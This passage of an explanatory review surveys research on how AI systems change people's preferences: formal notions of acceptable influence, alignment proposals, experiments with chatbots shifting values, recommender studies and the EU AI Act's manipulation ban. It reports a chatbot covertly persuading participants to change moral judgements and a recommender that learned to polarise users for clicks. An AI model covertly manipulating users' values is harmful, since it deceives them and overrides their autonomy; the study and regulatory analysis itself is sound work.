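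ParetoUD is the most attractive of the eight. It permits influence only if every version of the person would find the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor, cook Taylor and teacher Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule resembles a test from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a person should approve of a nudge both before and after it. But a single dissenting version can veto any influence. This rightly lets original Bob block his conversion, but it also lets tired Diana block the trainer.

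Carroll and colleagues find that all eight notions either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their toy examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would. Other notions are possible, and they claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

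Meta-preferences don't obviously avoid this result. In the model, a person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the machine does. A meta-preference that affects evaluation is therefore part of θ, and the machine can change it. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model expresses such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change from one reward function to another. That would describe Bob better but wouldn't settle his case, because his original and converted selves disagree about who he should be as well as what he should watch. Original Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, while converted Bob wants them even if he stops believing. Meta-preferences would help where all versions of a person share one, as when somebody wants to be healthy both before and after she smells chips.

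### Judging the system by its job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a narrow system, these would be criteria for its task. For a general-purpose assistant, they would describe what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values and has AI satisfy them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the results vary with time and context.

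This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because the jobs are different, even though the numbers are the same. People expect a personal trainer to push a client who would rather stay on the couch, but they don't expect a news service to convert its readers.

The other two authors are Franklin and Ashton, half of the team behind the 2022 call. In this 2024 paper they kept the call's premise that preferences change and depend on circumstances, and its doubts about inferring them from behaviour. They dropped its very broad definition of preference, and also the idea that AI should be aligned with preferences, properly understood. The call had objected to ignoring preference change, which suggests that taking it into account might be enough. A few months after the call, Ashton and Franklin still expected a recommender that learned meta-preferences to align better with what users want.

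The broader an AI's role is, the less it helps settle what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A good assistant might refuse or place the order. AI can also influence the people who negotiate the standards, so the regress could return for society as a whole. Standards have some protection because people argue about them in public, and one system would have to sway many of those people. That protection is weaker if most of them consult the same assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and don't claim to argue decisively for any one thesis.

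### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences in the picture but want designers to govern how they develop. They divide them into four layers: short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Their model resembles the DR-MDP, with two additions. It tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and it separates what the algorithm does from how the interface presents it, since designers and institutions control the latter. The system then tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

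- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, such as a job taken to support a family that leaves no time for the family.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer a different course.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move her preferences.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
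- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Considering beliefs separately helps in Bob's case. Once converted, Bob would endorse his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as final reward. Epistemic integrity rules out the conspiracy theories because they increase his factual errors, but it doesn't rule out nudging Diana.

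A pure change of taste, like Maya's, involves no false belief, so bounded influence matters a lot here. Kanwal and Tran compare the average preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor. The gap at each step must stay below δ<sub>max</sub>, and the total of the gaps must stay below a budget *B*. Unlike the 2022 penalty, this explicitly allows some influence. But comparing averages can miss large changes. If a system is equally likely to push a centrist 30 points left or 30 points right, the average shift is zero. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the size of *B*. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

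They credit the call with the idea of meta-preferences, but they use the word for their five constraints, which are rules that designers apply to everybody. In the call, a meta-preference belongs to a particular person, who may wish she liked mushrooms. The limit on influence would restrict an app even for someone who wants it to transform her tastes quickly, and this is the kind of case that led Ashton and Franklin to reject the earlier proposals.

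Kanwal and Tran also complain that most existing work addresses which values AI should follow and neglects how people form and revise them. Just before this, they cite the call as one of the works that had begun to identify the gap. The complaint would be unfair to the call, whose main aim was to get researchers to study how preferences form. A fairer criticism is that the call offered no method for controlling that process and lumped together the layers that Kanwal and Tran separate. They sketch such a method but report no experiment.

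### Where the answers part

These authors all accept that preferences change, and most accept that some influence is welcome. They disagree about how much special authority, if any, to give the preferences a user would have had without the system. Everitt's proposal gives those preferences full authority. Kanwal and Tran treat them as a reference point from which the system may depart by a limited amount. Ashton and Franklin give them no special standing, because the actual user may prefer the person she is becoming.

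They also disagree about whether anyone may overrule the user. Suppose she avoids running because she wrongly believes it will ruin her knees. Kanwal and Tran would let a system correct her if the evidence is reliable. Ashton and Franklin would have it ask her first, since the correction may change what she likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would decide based on what people have agreed a system in that role should do, so a health coaching app might correct her where a music app would not.

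More data won't settle either dispute, but it could show how much they matter. If an app can change what people watch but has little effect on what kind of person they want to be, asking for consent will usually work and the regress will seldom matter. If it can change that as easily as a taste in videos, the app may also have produced the user's consent, and someone else will have to set the limits.

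## Experiments and EU law since the call

### Conversations that shift values

Two experiments from 2026 bear on how easily AI changes people's deeper values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short chat with an AI model affects which values people put first. They preregistered the study and recruited 200 US adults. Three times, each participant read a real Reddit post asking for advice, wrote a reply, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each post described a different dilemma between someone's own interests and their ties to other people. In one, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away.

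Only the second round involved AI. A quarter of the participants chatted with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The questionnaire describes various people and asks how much the participant resembles each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much weight participants gave to personal values, such as independence and success, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. After the chats, this score had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third round, the differences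 had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

The third round took participants about six minutes, so the effect was very brief. But about a third of the narrowing in the gap between the groups came from the control group, whose score kept drifting upwards, and the people who had chatted had not quite returned to their starting score.

Because participants were randomly assigned to chat or not, something about the chats caused the shift. The chats took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. The shift came mainly from stronger support for personal success, while participants' concern for others hardly fell. The study doesn't show a change in behaviour, because nobody scored which course of action the participants' advice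 favoured. However, the advice participants gave repeated more words and ideas from their own chat than from another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues think the chats briefly made some values more prominent, and that a person's underlying values change slowly, over years. The call defines preference broadly enough to include a shift that lasts ten minutes. Their findings give little support to the worry that AI turns people into different people, but a person can make a decision while such a shift lasts.

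The result also complicates the proposal that a system should ask users which changes they want, because an assistant that asks at the end of a chat may record an answer that the chat produced. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before the chat, separately from it, or after a delay.

### When the chatbot tries to persuade

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work; in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below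 5, without telling the participant. For the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants rated each act again after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
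| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those right after the chat. Even so, the effect lasted, which is striking next to Rahman's result. One reason for the difference may be that this chatbot was trying to change people's minds. Another is that Teng and colleagues asked again about the same acts people had discussed, whereas Rahman and colleagues moved on to a new dilemma and new questions. Someone who judges the manager less harshly after two weeks may simply remember a good argument about that manager. To show that people's values had changed, the experimenters would need to ask about favouritism in another setting, such as a school or a football team.

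The chatbot's influence didn't reliably extend even to a closely related judgement, how severely each person deserved punishment. After two weeks, the overall effect on participants' answers to that question had disappeared, although people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment.

The design has a weakness like the one Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate a second time. The unrelated chats don't reveal this drift because their average combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the drift as an explanation for their results. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every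 act, but they did this only when the first rating was exactly 5.

The comparison with conversations about cats and dogs also can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussing the manager. Five minutes of neutral talk about the manager might have changed some ratings too. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, but they infer this from participants finding both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Asking participants directly whether they had noticed any manipulation would have given better evidence.

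Changes in factual belief can also last. Teng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A change in belief may last because the person has learned something, and correcting a belief need not change what she wants. The call's definition groups some of these beliefs with tastes, which makes it harder to say what the two chatbot experiments have in common with the conspiracy-theory study.

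### Recommenders and tastes

The call was mainly about recommenders rather than chatbots. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Rystrøm looked for signs that Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes. The study used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury devised for film ratings in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019). It estimates how much effort users must make before a system registers that their preferences have changed.

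A reader's score for thrillers depends on how highly she rates them and how well each book fits the genre. If that score rises above her usual range and later falls below it, the barrier is the sum of her scores in between. Scores of 4, 3 and 3 give a barrier of 10, while a single score of 3 gives a barrier of 3. A higher barrier means that she rated more books, or rated them more highly, before her score fell below that range.

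Rystrøm started with about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found about 50,000 users whose ratings changed in this way. Adjusted for how many books people rated, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades.

The trend is hard to attribute to the recommender. The data contain the ratings people posted but not what Amazon recommended to them, and there is no group of customers who shopped without recommendations. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed a great deal over those years. In addition, the measure exists only for people whose ratings changed, so a reader whom Amazon kept on thrillers for twenty years would have no score, even though the theory is about people like her. Rystrøm acknowledges most of these limits and says the study provides no "smoking gun".

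Rystrøm also describes a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which counts against a simple version of the feedback loop. The range of films users encountered narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations.

A Radboud University thesis, *What do you want to want?* (2022), tested a remedy close to the one Ashton and Franklin proposed. In a computer simulation, users could tell a recommender how they wanted their tastes to change, and the system adjusted its predictions to match. Their tastes moved in the direction they had chosen, but the predictions became less accurate. The recommendations also became much more alike, as did the users' tastes.

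A system that recommends things people don't like yet can be expected to lose some accuracy. The growing similarity is more worrying, because users could each get the change they asked for and still become more alike. Asking each of them for consent would not reveal this. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumed, so the result doesn't show that the effect happens to real users, though it is a reason to look for it.

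### The campaign to change the AI Act

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong turned to the law before they had such evidence. The European Commission had published a draft AI Act in April 2021. Its Article 5 would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong replied in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022). They wanted the law to draw on research about nudging and preference change, and to recognise that a company can exploit psychological differences between people. They also wanted it to count damage to someone's time, or to their right to an unmanipulated opinion, as harm.

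They developed the criticism in *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. They cite a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had only a small and statistically insignificant effect. A ban limited to such stimuli would therefore prohibit something that barely works and permit a recommender that openly arranges a page to keep people watching. They also call for informed consent to experiments that materially alter users' behaviour, and for audits of sludge.

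In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, say that Parliament amended the article partly in response to criticism, and they include the 2022 paper in that criticism. This is some support for giving Franklin and his co-authors part of the credit, but Zhong and colleagues also name other critics and don't show which of them persuaded Parliament.

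The amended text still referred only to distorting behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, asked for it to cover preferences as well. Their main argument is that a system might change someone's preferences now without visibly affecting what she does, and the harmful behaviour might follow much later, when nobody connects it with the system.

Their paper proposes banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. A second article on the OECD site, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, proposes the same ban, but only for cases likely to cause significant harm. The first paper keeps the call's broad definition of preference, so without a harm condition the ban might make much ordinary advertising illegal.

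### What the final law covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the bans in Article 5 took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it reads them, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Apart from the requirement that someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU, the ban on manipulation has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

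- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to decide in an informed way, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The main requests fared as follows:

| Request | Outcome |
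|---|---|
| Cover techniques that aren't subliminal | Granted |
| Protect people with exploitable psychological traits | Mostly refused. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The guidelines do say that messages tailored to other personal weaknesses can count as manipulative. |
| Count lost time and autonomy as harms | Not added. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They use autonomy to judge whether a system has distorted behaviour. |
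| Require informed consent for experiments on users' behaviour | Not in Article 5 |
| Require audits for sludge | Not in Article 5 |
| Cover preferences as well as behaviour | Refused |

Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. The Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, as the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Sludge on a large shopping site may therefore be illegal whether or not AI is involved.

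The guidelines also come closer to covering preferences than the article does. According to the European Commission, an influence can be subliminal if people are unaware of its effects on their "value- and opinion-formation". This closely resembles a definition that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had recommended, but they took it from other researchers, and the Commission doesn't give a source for its wording. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the criterion highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply.

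The Commission partly answers the argument about timing too. It says that a system can fall under the ban regardless of when the harm might appear, as with behaviour resembling addiction, provided that the harm is reasonably likely. A company therefore can't escape the ban just because it changed its users' preferences long before they hurt themselves. A regulator would still have to show a plausible link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The longer the delay, the more other influences the regulator would have to rule out, and better research on preference change would help with that.

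Under the guidelines, the ban can also apply when a system has learned manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it to. This could cover a recommender like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which learned to polarise its users because this brought more clicks. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

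The ban doesn't cover a change in preferences that leads to no harmful decision. An app that secretly made Maya fonder of the guitar would be legal under Article 5 as long as she came to no significant harm. It would probably also be legal for a company to use Teng and colleagues' chatbot to make its customers more tolerant of nepotism. Both would be changing people in ways they hadn't agreed to, which is what Franklin and colleagues object to. The Commission nevertheless wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

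That is a reasonable position for a criminal-style prohibition, because no one can yet prove much about how a particular system affects a particular person's tastes. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, since a duty to measure and report such effects would restrict companies much less than a ban. The OECD article had asked for companies to identify impermissible manipulation as well as avoid it.

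### The name "Preference Science"

Researchers are studying the subject, but the name doesn't seem to have caught on. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical analysis, cites the call alongside papers on how personalised recommendations amplify preferences and interact with opinions. Kanwal and Tran cite the call as having helped identify a gap. Teng and colleagues don't cite it, and Rystrøm instead cites its authors' paper on the AI Act. Rahman and colleagues classify their study as psychology and human–computer interaction.

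Preference Science is thus still a proposal that people cite rather than a recognised field. The lack of a name matters mainly because researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. One of these studies uses a questionnaire about values, another ratings of immoral acts and a third reviews of books. A reader therefore can't tell whether chatbots change people more than recommenders do, or only affect something that is easier to change.
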